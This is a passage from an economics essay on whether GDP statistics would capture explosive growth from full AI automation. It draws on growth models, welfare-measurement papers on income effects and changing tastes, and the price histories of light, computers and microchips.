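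This argument also works without homothetic preferences. The economy would pass through the same prices and quantities in the same order, only sooner, so a chained index would record the same total growth in a hundredth of the time. Statisticians would have to update the weights much more often than once a year, though.

Trammell sees two gaps in the argument. Some research may have to happen in sequence, so more or faster researchers couldn't speed it up much. Robots might also change which products people invent, as well as how soon, and a different set of products could have a lower growth rate. The 7.2-fold figure also assumes that growth would have continued at 2% for a thousand years without robots, which is far from certain.

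### What growth models need for growth of 20% or 30%

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, made an earlier version of the case based on history. Davidson observed that world output growth had accelerated over the past 10,000 years and explained this with a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. AI that could replace workers and researchers would restore it, because an economy can turn extra output into more AI. Davidson concluded that growth above 30% a year by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. By contrast, all the economists in a survey Davidson cited thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year, although the survey had not asked them about AI.

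Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, set out the conditions more precisely. The main one is that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rises above 1. It is at most 1 today, so a shortage of workers limits what extra machines can add. Above 1, machines can drive growth by themselves. Machines must also be able to make what people consume. If robots could build other robots but people remained essential to consumer services, those services would still limit consumption.

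Automating research alone would do much less. By Trammell and Korinek's figures, it would raise the long-run rate of technical progress from a third to half of the population growth rate, though progress would be temporarily faster as investment in research surged.

The elasticity does not have to start above 1. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital and labour can be complements at any given level of automation, but machines take over more tasks as data and capital accumulate. Accumulating either one alone produces only finite growth, while accumulating both makes output infinite in finite time. This result shows how strong the feedback is in the model rather than what an actual economy could do.

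Growth also requires enough investment. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which saving from capital and artificial-labour income covers the investment that further automation needs. An economy could therefore have the necessary technology but save too little to reach breakaway. Trammell and Korinek think such a shortfall is unlikely to last, because the return on capital would be very high and, under standard assumptions, people could not cut their saving fast enough to stop growth from accelerating.

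Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put numbers on the saving condition. In their model, growth exceeds 30% a year if the cost of the hardware for one AI worker is at most

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is again the fraction of output that the economy invests. If s is 20%, the limit is about $15,000. That was also roughly their estimate, at 2023 prices, of the cost of enough computing to match a human brain. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. But they expected hardware prices to halve every 2.5 years, which would bring the cost back to $15,000 in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out robot bodies, and a single industrial robot cost around $100,000.

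Natural resources could slow growth too. Trammell and Korinek suppose that land and other resources earn a constant 5% of income and machines earn the rest. Long-run growth is then the rate of technical progress divided by 0.05, so if technical progress is 1% a year, output grows 20% a year. With the same technical progress, output would grow 1.5% a year in an economy where capital earns a third of income and the number of workers is fixed. Resources earn a constant share only if the elasticity of substitution between them and other inputs is 1. If it is below 1, their share rises towards 100% and they eventually slow growth.

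Epoch AI's simulation, *GATE* (2025), combines several of these mechanisms. Computing power automates tasks, which raises output and pays for more computing power. In the simulation, world growth reaches 2 to 20 times its recent rate of about 3%. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, while growth above 30% requires AI to do roughly 50–70%. They also tried a version in which displaced workers find no new tasks, AI companies capture only part of the benefits of their research, and investors are unsure how much AI can automate. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

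Other models produce lower figures. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a scenario by Korinek and Suh in which full automation takes 20 years and growth settles at 18% a year. RAND compares AI that only assists people with AI that can replace them completely, and finds that the second adds an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual GDP growth. That would still be a large increase for a rich country growing at about 2% a year.

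Events have not tested the forecasts made before 2025, because they depend on AI that can do most or all work. Erdil and Besiroglu, for example, thought growth above 30% this century was about as likely as not if such AI arrives. GATE's default run did predict 23% growth in 2027. Potlogea and Ho called this extremely unlikely when they published it, and the world economy was growing far more slowly than that at the end of 2026. The same run put the recommended AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project. These errors are a good reason not to use the model to predict dates.

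AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) judged in May that current data favoured the sceptics. But this is weak evidence about full automation because, as Trammell and Korinek point out, economic statistics would give little warning if AI research set off a sudden acceleration.

The models also cannot show whether GDP would record the change. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper for the GATE model, acknowledges that the model leaves out income effects and most differences between goods. A comment under the LessWrong post *On Not Feeling the AGI* points out that the model in effect has only one consumer good, which rules out a Baumol effect between goods by assumption.

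Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that competent statistical agencies would keep making large measurement errors in the same direction, especially since their budgets and tools should improve as the economy grows. But their proof that GDP growth tracks consumers' utility assumes homothetic preferences, so it doesn't address the problem that concerns Trammell.

### When new goods never stop arriving

Trammell built a model to show how GDP growth could stay constant while output of every existing good explodes. It has an endless line of goods, numbered continuously from n = 0 upwards. Each person's utility is

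u = ∫ (1 − e^(−xₙ)) dn

where xₙ is the quantity of good n and the integral adds up over all goods. As in the string-quartet example, the utility from any one good is limited.

Productivity in good n at time t is 1 ÷ (n − t) until t reaches n, when it becomes infinite and the good becomes free. A good's price equals i, the number of years until it becomes free. Good 5 therefore costs 5 in year 0, 1 in year 4, and nothing from year 5 on. Trammell fixes total spending at ¼ to keep the algebra simple.

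People divide their budget so that the last dollar spent on each good adds the same utility. This means e^(−x) ÷ i is the same for every good they buy, and with a budget of ¼ it equals 1. So

x = −ln i

and people buy nothing that is more than a year from becoming free. Spending on a good is its price times its quantity, or −i ln i. Adding this up over all the goods people buy gives ¼, as it should, so each good's weight in GDP is −4i ln i. As time passes, i falls by 1 a year, so x rises by 1/i a year. The growth rate of a good's quantity is therefore 1 ÷ (−i ln i).

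| Years until the good is free (i) | Quantity bought | Weight in GDP (average = 1) | Growth rate of quantity, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1,055% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 400% |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 1.47 | 273% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.92 | 434% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.18 | 2,171% |

In every row, the weight times the growth rate is 400%, apart from rounding. Real GDP growth is the average of these products, so it is always 400% a year, a continuous rate that multiplies GDP by about 55 each year. A year later, the table would contain the same numbers for goods further along the line.

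The 400% figure is arbitrary. If the goods took a hundred times as long to become free, growth would be 4% a year. In both cases, growth stays constant even though output of each good grows faster and faster as it approaches infinity. By then people spend almost nothing on that good and have moved on to goods that are still scarce.

Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open as many free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books. He tentatively suggests that something similar explains why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since the demographic transition. Before then, extra output mostly supported more people, but it has since mostly gone into new kinds of goods. Horii (2024) reaches a related result from a different model in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*. If a constant number of new goods appears each year,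 official statistics can show steady percentage growth even though the quantity, quality and variety of goods are not growing exponentially.

Trammell's model leaves out robots that build robots, because its total resources are fixed and only productivity changes. If the economy had four times the resources, people would be better off at every moment, but GDP growth would be 200%, not 400%. If the resources were interchangeable robots whose number grew 30% a year, real GDP growth would be 30% plus a contribution from rising productivity. That contribution would shrink towards zero as the economy grew, but total growth would never drop below 30%. The model therefore shows that GDP growth can fail to reflect faster productivity growth in individual goods, but not that it can fail to reflect a rapidly growing robot workforce that can make whatever people want next.

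### Goods in fixed supply

Robots cannot increase the supply of everything. Trammell lists several goods that might permanently hold back GDP growth:

- natural resources used in production
- natural resources that people enjoy directly, such as beaches
- historical artefacts
- fast routes for people and their property, such as restricted road lanes and flight paths for private jets
- some aspects of governance
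- the human touch, where people want a person to do the work

A good in fixed supply can start with a small share of spending and later dominate it. Suppose it takes 5% of spending at first, while output of everything else grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two is 0.5, GDP growth starts at 28.5%, falls to about 15% after ten years and is below 3% after about 17. Real GDP cannot rise more than 20-fold. If σ is 0.8, growth takes almost 40 years to halve, and the limit is 160,000-fold. In both cases, GDP would show explosive growth before the scarce good stopped it.

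Natural resources do not look like an immediate constraint on growth. Trammell and Korinek put the natural resource share of income below 5%, with no appreciable rise, and note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that only about 1.5% of habitable land is built up. Even if land use had to grow in proportion to output, output could grow 30% a year for about 16 years before habitable land ran out.

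The limit that the human touch places on growth is harder to assess, because it depends on what people want. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a pessimistic case in which people insist that humans provide a quarter of what they buy, and σ is one third. Real GDP could still rise eightfold as workers moved into those services. Growth would average 30% a year if this took eight years, but less than 6% if it took 40.

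Trammell puts the chance that some good in fixed supply permanently limits GDP growth, before growth has risen more than tenfold, at about one in three. In the other two thirds of cases, his central guess is the octopus figure, which implies growth a million or more times today's rate. He is very unsure of it, though. He gives a one-in-four chance that growth in those cases peaks at no more than ten times today's rate, and says it could even be slower than today. Adding the two possibilities gives

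⅓ + ¼ × ⅔ = ½

so his median forecast, as of August 2026, is that growth peaks at about ten times today's rate, or 20–30% a year. These are personal judgements and he presents them as such. But they do show that even someone who thinks GDP is a poor measure of prosperity expects full automation to be more likely than not to raise it dramatically.

Trammell also points out that most of these bottlenecks are optional. If governments banned people from renting out beaches or selling historical artefacts and human labour, spending would return to goods that robots can make more of, and real GDP would again grow explosively. People would be worse off, just as they would be without string quartets in his earlier example.

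### What each side needs to be true of demand

For full automation to show up in GDP, people would have to keep spending a substantial part of their money on things that rapidly multiplying machines can make. Their demand for today's goods could level off as they switched to products nobody has yet imagined, as long as the same robots could make those too. Goods in fixed supply would have to remain a small share of spending, which requires that people accept substitutes, such as an artificial beach for a natural one.

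For GDP growth to stay modest, people would have to tire of each product about as fast as machines made it abundant. They would also have to shift their spending to goods whose output could not grow quickly, because those goods were in fixed supply, needed human labour, or came from specialised machines that were slow to reproduce.

Past spending is a limited guide to which of these is more likely. According to Trammell, the economist James Bessen has documented that several important categories of goods took up a rising and then a falling share of spending as they became abundant. That supports the idea that people shift their spending to other goods, but it does not show how quickly output of those other goods could grow if robots were making them.

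## Whether changing incomes and tastes break the link between GDP and welfare

When AI makes a product abundant, people may spend a smaller share of their money on it because it has become cheap (a substitution effect), because they have grown richer (an income effect), or because their tastes have changed. Real GDP growth gives the product less weight in all three cases, but a chained index measures the welfare gain correctly only when the cause is substitution. With the other two causes, it can overstate or understate the gain, depending on whose preferences one uses.

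### One GDP figure, two possible gains

Suppose AI cuts the price of software from $4 to $1 a unit, nursing costs $1 throughout, and each person always has $100 to spend.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Software: price | $4 | $1 |
| Software: spending | $80 | $50 |
| Software: units bought | 20 | 50 |
| Nursing: price | $1 | $1 |
| Nursing: spending | $20 | $50 |
| Nursing: units bought | 20 | 50 |

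Both quantities rise 2.5-fold, so real GDP per person does too, whichever formula statisticians use.

Perhaps people always want software and nursing in equal amounts, so σ is 0 and the fall in price explains the whole shift in spending. At the old prices, 50 units of each would have cost $250, and no cheaper combination would have been as good. The price fall was therefore worth as much as a rise in income from $100 to $250, which is the same 2.5-fold gain that real GDP shows.

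But perhaps people readily swap one product for the other, with σ equal to 1. The price fall alone would then have left software's share at 80%, so something else must have reduced it to 50%. Suppose the cause was higher income, and that anyone as well off as people are at the end splits spending evenly at any prices. For them, half as much software with twice as much nursing is just as good. At the old prices, $200 would have bought 25 units of software and 100 of nursing, which is as good as 50 of each. The gain is therefore only 2-fold, and real GDP overstates it.

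Prices and spending could also be the same in both cases at every date in between, so no formula using only these figures could determine which gain was the true one.

### A welfare measure with different weights

The $250 and $200 in the example are equivalent variations. An equivalent variation is the change in initial income that, at initial prices, would have left people as well off as the actual changes did. Baqaee and Burstein (2023), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, use it to measure welfare based on people's preferences at the end of the period.

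Let I be income, pᵢ the price of good i, and sᵢ the share of spending that people actually devote to it at each date. Let sᵢ* be the share that people with the final preferences and the final standard of living would have devoted to it at that date's prices. Measured in logs, the two growth figures are

chained growth = change in ln I − ∫ Σ sᵢ dln pᵢ

welfare growth = change in ln I − ∫ Σ sᵢ* dln pᵢ

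where dln pᵢ is a small proportional change in price and ∫ adds up these changes over the whole period. Subtracting one from the other gives

welfare growth − chained growth = ∫ Σ (sᵢ − sᵢ*) dln pᵢ

In the σ = 1 case, sᵢ* for software is 0.5 throughout. Software's price falls four-fold, so welfare growth is 0.5 × ln 4 = 0.69, a doubling. The chained index starts with a software weight of 0.8 that falls gradually to 0.5, so its growth is 0.92, a 2.5-fold increase.

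If substitution is the only reason spending shifts, sᵢ* changes along with sᵢ and the gap is zero. This fits the earlier proof that real growth tracks welfare under homothetic preferences. But an income effect or a change of taste alters sᵢ* from the start of the period. Baqaee and Burstein give the example of healthcare, on which Americans spend more now that they are older and richer. The welfare measure weights the price changes of 1950 by what people wanted in 2014, whereas a chained index uses what they wanted in 1950.

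Calculating sᵢ* requires only the final year's spending shares and the elasticities of substitution. Economists don't need to know how demand for each good responds to income, or how tastes have changed.

### Why Baumol's effect may count double

Baqaee and Burstein apply the same reasoning to productivity in 61 private US industries between 1947 and 2014. They weight each industry's TFP growth by its sales relative to GDP, because a gain in one industry also lowers costs for the industries that buy from it.

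| Weights | TFP growth, 1947–2014 | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1947 shares | 78% | 0.9% |
| Updated continually (chained) | 60% | 0.7% |
| Fixed at 2014 shares | 46% | 0.6% |

The drop from 78% to 60% is the Baumol effect, which Baqaee and Burstein call Baumol's cost disease. If industries' shares changed only through substitution, 60% is also the correct figure for welfare. If changes in incomes and tastes caused the entire shift, the 2014 shares are the right weights for the whole period. Welfare-relevant productivity then grew 46%, and the Baumol effect lowers growth by 32 percentage points instead of 18.

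The effect is roughly twice as large in the welfare measure as in a chained index because the shares moved fairly steadily. Over the period, the chained index's weights average about halfway between those of 1947 and 2014, so it includes about half the effect of the shift. The welfare measure uses the 2014 weights throughout, so it includes the full effect.

These are extreme cases, and the truth probably lies between them. In Baqaee and Burstein's model of the US economy, welfare-relevant growth is 46% when every elasticity is 1. Lowering the elasticity between narrow categories of consumer goods to 0.5 raises growth to 54%, and doing the same for narrow categories of materials raises it to 55%. Lowering the elasticity between the broad sectors of primary production, manufacturing and services leaves growth at 46%. The size of the overstatement therefore depends mainly on how easily people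 and firms switch between similar products.

Consumption data give a similar result. Measured by a chained index, US consumption per person rose about 4.3-fold between 1947 and 2019. If income effects and tastes explain all the changes in spending, welfare rose about 3.5-fold.

On this measure, GDP growth overstates the gain in welfare, whereas Coey and Wentworth worry that slow GDP growth hides abundance. People in 2014 wanted more services than people in 1947 did, and services were cheap relative to manufactured goods in 1947. At 1947 prices, people in 2014 would therefore have needed less extra income than GDP growth suggests to be as well off as they were. If AI made software abundant and richer people then cared mostly about nursing, much of the recorded growth might likewise be in things they no longer wanted much more of.

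### Judging by earlier preferences

The result reverses if we use people's initial preferences. In the software example, people initially spend 80% of their money on software. With σ equal to 1, they would need only $33 at the new prices to be as well off as they were with $100 at the old ones. By that standard the gain is threefold, and real GDP understates it. This second measure, called compensating variation, is how much of their final income people could give up and still be as well off as before.

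For US productivity, the corresponding figure is 78%, calculated with 1947 weights. Baqaee and Burstein show that for small changes the chained index lies midway between the two measures. The US chained figure, 60%, is also roughly midway between 46% and 78%.

Baqaee and Burstein prefer to measure welfare using the later preferences. They follow the economists Franklin Fisher and Karl Shell, who argued in 1968 that practical questions about the cost of living concern people's current tastes. This is reasonable when looking back from 2014 to 1947, but less persuasive for forecasts about AI, since people deciding now what to do about AI have today's tastes, not those of 2050. Baqaee and Burstein also say that the measure based on initial preferences is more convenient for forecasts, because it starts from spending shares that economists can already observe.

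If incomes have changed but tastes have not, both measures give the same answer about whether people are better off. They differ on the size of the gain because one expresses it in income at the old prices and the other in income at the new prices. In the example, the 2-fold and 3-fold gains can therefore be the same improvement for the same person.

Growth in real consumption is the same at every base year's prices only if preferences are homothetic, a result that Samuelson and Swamy (1974) call the homogeneity theorem in *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality*. When preferences are not homothetic, anyone who reports a growth rate has to choose whose standard of living, or which year's prices, to measure it by, and better data would not remove the need to choose.

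A chained index avoids making that choice explicitly, but its result depends on the order of events. Baqaee and Burstein illustrate this with a model of the 2020 Covid recession. In the version where firms and consumers find it hardest to substitute, real consumption falls about 10% if people's demands shift before supply contracts, and about 16% if supply contracts first. If demand shifts first in the downturn and also returns to normal first, measured real consumption can end up to 6% above where it began, even though every price and quantity is back at its original level. Trammell's string quartet example has a similar effect, but the Covid example needs no new goods and covers a single recession.

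### What richer households buy

Jaravel and Lashkari (2023), in *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences*, estimate income effects directly, without needing elasticities of substitution. They assume that households have the same preferences, so richer households' purchases today show what others would buy with more money. This lets them use the difference in inflation between rich and poor households to correct measured growth.

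The US data cover 598 categories of spending. Between 1955 and 2019, prices rose about 875% for the poorest households but 700% for the richest, so luxuries became cheaper relative to necessities. The next table shows the effect on growth in average consumption per household.

| Measure | Total growth, 1955–2019 | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional index | 270% | 2.07% |
| Corrected, at 1984 prices | 267% | 2.05% |
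| Corrected, at 2019 prices | 232% | 1.89% |

The choice of prices affects measured growth, as Jaravel and Lashkari illustrate with burgers and mobile phones. In their example, phones become much cheaper relative to burgers between 1970 and 2020, and people want relatively more phones as they get richer. Growth at 1970 prices is faster than a conventional index shows, because people come to want phones just as phones become cheap. Growth at 2020 prices is slower than the index shows, because people in 1970 were poorer and mostly wanted burgers, which were relatively cheap then, so they were better off than the index implies.

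The correction at 2019 prices and Baqaee and Burstein's measure both give slower growth than the official method, but they aren't directly comparable because equivalent variation uses the *initial* prices. At initial prices, Jaravel and Lashkari find that conventional growth is too low. At 1984 prices, average real consumption in 2019 was about 1.5% higher than the conventional figure.

The two papers differ because they make different assumptions about what people want as they get richer. Income effects can produce Baqaee and Burstein's 46% only if rising incomes drew spending towards industries with slow productivity growth, whose prices would tend to rise faster. Jaravel and Lashkari, however, find that richer households tend to buy things whose prices have risen more slowly. Their estimates before 1984 are less certain because they have detailed spending surveys from that period only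 for 1960 and 1972. But the pattern also holds after 1984, when the data are good.

This makes it unlikely that income effects were the main reason spending moved to slow-growing industries. The other possible reasons are substitution, which a chained index measures correctly, and changes in taste. Jaravel and Lashkari examine one such change, population ageing. Older people face higher inflation, but the correction for ageing is much smaller than the correction for income. The 46% figure therefore looks more like a lower limit than a best estimate.

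The evidence of changing tastes is stronger for individual products. Using shopping records for groceries and other non-durable goods, Baqaee and Burstein find that cumulative inflation from 2004 to 2019, judged by 2019 tastes, was 4.3 percentage points higher than a chained index shows. Products that people came to want more also tended to become more expensive. But this estimate assumes that the products did not change. If they sold better at higher prices because they had improved in ways the data missed, people were better off than the index shows, not worse off. The same problem would arise with AI products, whose quality changes quickly.

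A correction of 0.18 percentage points a year would hardly matter to anyone watching for growth of 10% or 30%. But it could be much larger in an economy transformed by AI. Baqaee and Burstein's approximation for income effects in a simple economy is

welfare growth − chained growth ≈ ½ × average productivity growth × C

where C is the covariance between goods' productivity growth and their income elasticities, which measure how strongly demand for each good responds to income. If productivity in every good grew ten times as fast, C would also be ten times as large, and the gap would be a hundred times as large. As a fraction of growth, it would be ten times as large. The approximation is reliable only for fairly small changes, but it shows why a minor error in ordinary times might not stay minor.

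GDP growth would understate the welfare gain, measured at today's prices, if AI mostly made cheaper the things people want more of as they get richer, such as personal tutoring or travel, and overstate it if AI mostly made cheaper the things richer people lose interest in.

### Price cuts that come before people can use them

If AI halves the cost of running a private jet, most households' inflation does not change, because they don't buy private flights. If they become rich enough to buy them twenty years later, they will benefit from the lower cost, but the gain will not appear in their inflation rate because the price fell before they started buying.

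*Inequality and Measured Growth* (Oberfield, 2023) presents a model in which welfare improves at the same rate on both of the long-run growth paths it compares. Yet the model is consistent with three facts about the United States over the past half-century that appear to imply living standards are improving more slowly, especially for the poor: inequality has risen, measured productivity growth has fallen, and prices have risen faster for the poor than for the rich.

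In the model, households' preferences change with income, and innovation targets the goods with the largest markets. A fall in a good's cost helps a household only temporarily if the household later becomes rich enough to buy other goods instead. Oberfield points out that standard inflation measures leave out cost reductions that happened before the household began buying a good. The model illustrates what could happen and does not estimate how much US growth the statistics have missed. But it shows that the slowdown in measured productivity need not mean an equal slowdown in welfare.

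### Demand for goods that do not yet exist

New goods raise a harder problem, because people cannot reveal how much they want something that nobody can buy. Fisher and Shell were uneasy about the usual assumption that consumers had preferences over new goods even before they knew such goods were possible. Trammell's examples rely on the same assumption, since people's preferences include string quartets before anyone invents them.

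The estimated welfare gain can depend entirely on the assumption about why spending shifted. Suppose that products invented with AI eventually take 90% of spending, that the elasticity of substitution between products (σ) is 3, and that incomes and the prices of older products don't change. If people would always have wanted the new products but could not get them at any price, Baqaee and Burstein's formula implies that their arrival is equivalent to a 3.2-fold rise in income, or a tenfold rise if σ is 2. But if people could have bought the products all along at the same prices and only later developed a taste for them, the gain is zero, even though their spending afterwards would be the same.

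Researchers can at least ask whether a product was on sale before people started buying it. If it was not, they cannot observe whether earlier generations would have wanted it. Jaravel and Lashkari's method cannot help with forecasts either, because even the richest households today do not buy products that have not been invented. Baqaee and Burstein's preferred measure starts from how people divide their spending in the final year, so nobody can calculate it for an AI transformation until that transformation has happened.

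## What falling prices of light, computers and goods did to measured growth

Economists can study earlier goods that became almost free, though they can't yet look back on an AI transformation. Artificial light has become thousands of times cheaper since 1800, and computer chips became more than 10,000 times cheaper between the mid-1980s and 2014. Yet US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. This may be because price indexes missed much of the gain, or because these goods had little weight in GDP even with prices measured correctly.

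### The price of light

Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, used light to test price indexes because buyers have always wanted the same thing from it, however much lamps have changed. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 20 pounds of wood, timed the fire and measured its brightness with a light meter, then did the same with a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil. The wood gave three hours of flickering light, while an eggcup of oil burned all day and more brightly.

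The next table shows how much light 60 hours of work would buy at different dates, measured in the running time of one modern bulb.

| Source of light | Running time of a modern bulb |
|---|---|
| Wood fire, prehistory | 54 minutes |
| Carbon-filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days |
| Tungsten-filament bulb, 1920 | more than 5 months |
| Light bulb, 1990 | 10 years |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, about 1992 | 52 years |

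The total gain is about 500,000-fold, though some of it comes from higher wages rather than cheaper light.

A conventional index follows the prices of products such as candles and lamp fuel. It misses the saving when people switch to a better product, or when a new lamp gets more light from the same energy. Nordhaus found that such indexes overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century, and so understated the growth in output of light by the same factor. In a passage quoted by AIER, a US think tank, Nordhaus estimates that lighting efficiency improved 900-fold between 1800 and 1992. Conventional indexes therefore seem to have missed nearly all of the improvement. Spread over 192 years, though, the error is only about 3.5–4% a year.

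That error would have had little effect on total growth, because light is a small part of spending. If light made up 1% of spending throughout, correcting its price would raise real growth by about 0.04 percentage points a year, or 7% over the whole period.

*Seven centuries of energy services* (2006) finds that by 2000 light in the United Kingdom cost less than one three-thousandth of its 1800 price, while each person used 6,500 times as much. Spending on light per person therefore rose at most about 2.2-fold, while GDP per person rose 15-fold. Light's share of income, and so its weight in GDP, fell to about a seventh of its 1800 level. If income had no separate effect on that share, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between light and everything else was about 0.76.

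Suppose that light took 1% of British spending in 1800. At 1800 prices, the light that one person used in 2000 would be worth 65 times GDP per person in 1800, or more than four times actual GDP per person in 2000. In a share-weighted index, light would raise GDP per person by only 4% or 5% over the two centuries. The index figure is much closer to what buyers gained, since hardly anyone in 1800 would have given up food and shelter for thousands of extra candles.

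### From light to real wages

Errors in the price index for light matter more for measured growth if other price indexes have similar faults. Gordon (2021) recounts in *Apparel Prices 1914-1993 and the Hulten/Bruegel Paradox* that Nordhaus speculated about how such faults would affect estimates of real wages. Official data imply that real wages rose by a factor of 13 to 18 between 1800 and 1992. The true factor would be about 40 if price indexes overstated inflation by 0.5% a year, and about 190 if they overstated it by 1.4% a year.

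The economist Charles Hulten objected that the higher figure implies that people in 1800 were impossibly poor. Gordon illustrates the objection with a household income of $143 a year in 1992 prices, enough for 1.3 pounds of potatoes a day and nothing else. Extending the same error back to 1569 leaves a household with 0.8 ounces of potatoes a day, but the people in paintings by Pieter Bruegel the Elder, who died that year, look better fed.

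The potato calculation isn't quite decisive. The $143 comes from an average price index, and if food prices had risen more than the average since 1800, a household then could have bought more potatoes than $143 bought in 1992. But for the household to eat ten times as much, food prices would need to have risen ten times as much as the average. More likely, the error found in light does not apply to everything people buy.

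Gordon offers evidence that some indexes have instead understated price increases. The official consumer price index implies that clothing prices rose 7.6-fold between 1914 and 1993, while the median dress price in the Sears catalogue rose 32.7-fold. Using a hedonic index, which adjusts for quality, Gordon found hardly any improvement in dresses that could explain the gap. Official statisticians had matched identical items from one year to the next, so they missed price rises that came with new styles. The evidence is strongest for women's dresses, and Gordon extends it to other clothing by assumption. Clothing takes a much larger share of household budgets than light does, so a smaller error in its price can matter more.

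Statisticians have also been slow to include new goods in price indexes. Room air conditioners entered the Sears catalogue in 1952 but the consumer price index only in 1964, so the index missed any price falls in between. Korinek and McKelvey cite the economist Jerry Hausman's estimate that leaving out mobile phones overstated official telephone inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year.

So history gives good reason to distrust the measured price of a particular product over a long period, but much less reason to multiply total growth by a similar factor.

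### Computers before and after chain-weighting

Statisticians did record the collapse in computer prices, and for a time this made US growth figures less accurate. In the mid-1980s BEA began adjusting computer prices for quality with a hedonic method, and the new index showed enormous price falls. But BEA was still valuing each year's output at the prices of a fixed base year, so, as Whelan explains, the more accurate computer prices made the substitution bias more severe. An accurate price index for AI would similarly distort measured growth in an economy that still used old price weights.

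Jones reports that US growth in 1998 was 6.6% at 1992 prices but just under 4% with chain weights. Fixed prices could also understate a boom if they came from late in the period, the practice that worries Wentworth. US manufacturing output grew 1.7% a year between 1977 and 1987 when measured at 1987 prices, but 2.7% a year with chain weights.

Chaining then made new mistakes possible, because the real outputs of different products no longer sum to the real total. The table below compares calculations that simply add chained series with calculations that use the appropriate weights.

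| | Ratio or sum of real series | Appropriate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Computers' contribution to annual US growth, 1996–98 | 1.7 points | 0.6 points |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of equipment investment, 1970 to 1998 | 7% to 50% | 22% to 34% |
| Average depreciation rate of US capital, 1960 to 1997 | 4.0% to 8.3% | 5.8% to 7.0% |
| Equipment and software investment relative to GDP, 1950 to 2000 | 3% to nearly 12% | 6% to about 10% |

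The last row comes from Jones and the others from Whelan. In every case the mistaken calculation makes technology appear to have changed the economy more than it did. The depreciation error is the least obvious. Computers wear out or become obsolete quickly, and real investment in them grows faster than the real stock of older capital. Dividing chained total depreciation by the chained total capital stock then makes capital as a whole appear to wear out faster and faster, even if the depreciation rate of each type of equipment never changes.

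Computers still added 0.6 points to growth in 1996–98, despite a weight of roughly 1% of GDP, because their output grew about 60% a year. Whelan also calculates that information-processing equipment accounted for 63% of the increase in real equipment investment between 1980 and 1998, up from 51% between 1960 and 1980. Several economists using growth accounting concluded that high technology was central to the acceleration in US productivity in the late 1990s. Chain-weighted statistics recorded a technology boom, but a far smaller one than the growth of computing alone would suggest.

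### Chips that the official index left behind

After 2000, a new problem in the official price index for computer chips caused it to understate how fast prices were falling. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, studied microprocessors, which made up about half of US semiconductor shipments. Between 2009 and 2013 their preferred index fell 42% a year, while the official producer price index fell 6% a year. Over four years, those rates compound to falls of 89% and 22%.

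The official chip price index barely moved because Intel, the dominant maker, changed how it listed its prices. Intel used to cut the price of each chip as newer ones arrived. Every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 or 2001 became cheaper within a year, but only about a fifth of those it introduced after 2009 did. The index used the matched-model method, which relies on those cuts, and Intel had largely stopped making them, at least in its published prices.

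Chip performance on standard tests rose 29% a year between 2004 and 2013, more slowly than the 60% a year of the 1990s. The average list price of newly introduced chips fell 11% a year between 2000 and 2013, even before any adjustment for quality. With performance rising and list prices falling, it is hard to see how the price of a given level of performance could have been almost flat.

Byrne and colleagues' quality adjustment worked only when they measured the performance users got from a chip. They also built hedonic indexes from technical characteristics such as clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip performs each second. Clock speed stopped rising after 2004 because chips were overheating, and Intel improved performance by other means. An index that relied on clock speed therefore missed much of the improvement, as the official index did.

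The errors could be even larger for AI. Korinek and McKelvey's AI price index falls 94% a year, and they note that statistical agencies treat quality-adjusted price falls of 20–30% a year as outliers.

The error in chip price data hardly changed measured US GDP growth, because most chips are intermediate inputs and net exports of chips were small. A faster fall in chip prices also did not give the chip industry a larger weight in GDP.

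### A small share for a general-purpose technology

Jones shows that information technology's share of US value added has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% since 1985, even as computers spread into nearly every workplace. Jones attributes this to weak links, with rapid price falls outweighing the growth in use.

Between 1970 and 1998, information-processing equipment became about 78% cheaper relative to equipment in general, as the two sets of shares in the earlier table imply. Over the same period, its share of business spending on equipment rose from 22% to 34%. This complicates the explanation above, because that share would have fallen if σ had been well below 1 and nothing else had changed. Either new uses for computers must have offset the effect of the lower price, or businesses must have found it fairly easy to replace other equipment with computers.

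The overall share has stayed stable because cheaper computing reduced spending on existing uses while new uses increased it. We can't tell from today's small share which effect will be stronger when AI takes over more kinds of work, an uncertainty that Aghion and colleagues identified in their model.

### How much the Baumol effect has slowed growth

Light and computers are examples of the fast-growing side of the economy. Estimates of the Baumol effect also need the slow side.

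Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested Baumol's predictions on US industry data for 1948–2001 by comparing industries with fast and slow productivity growth. As Baumol had argued, industries with stagnant technology had clearly rising relative prices and falling relative real output.

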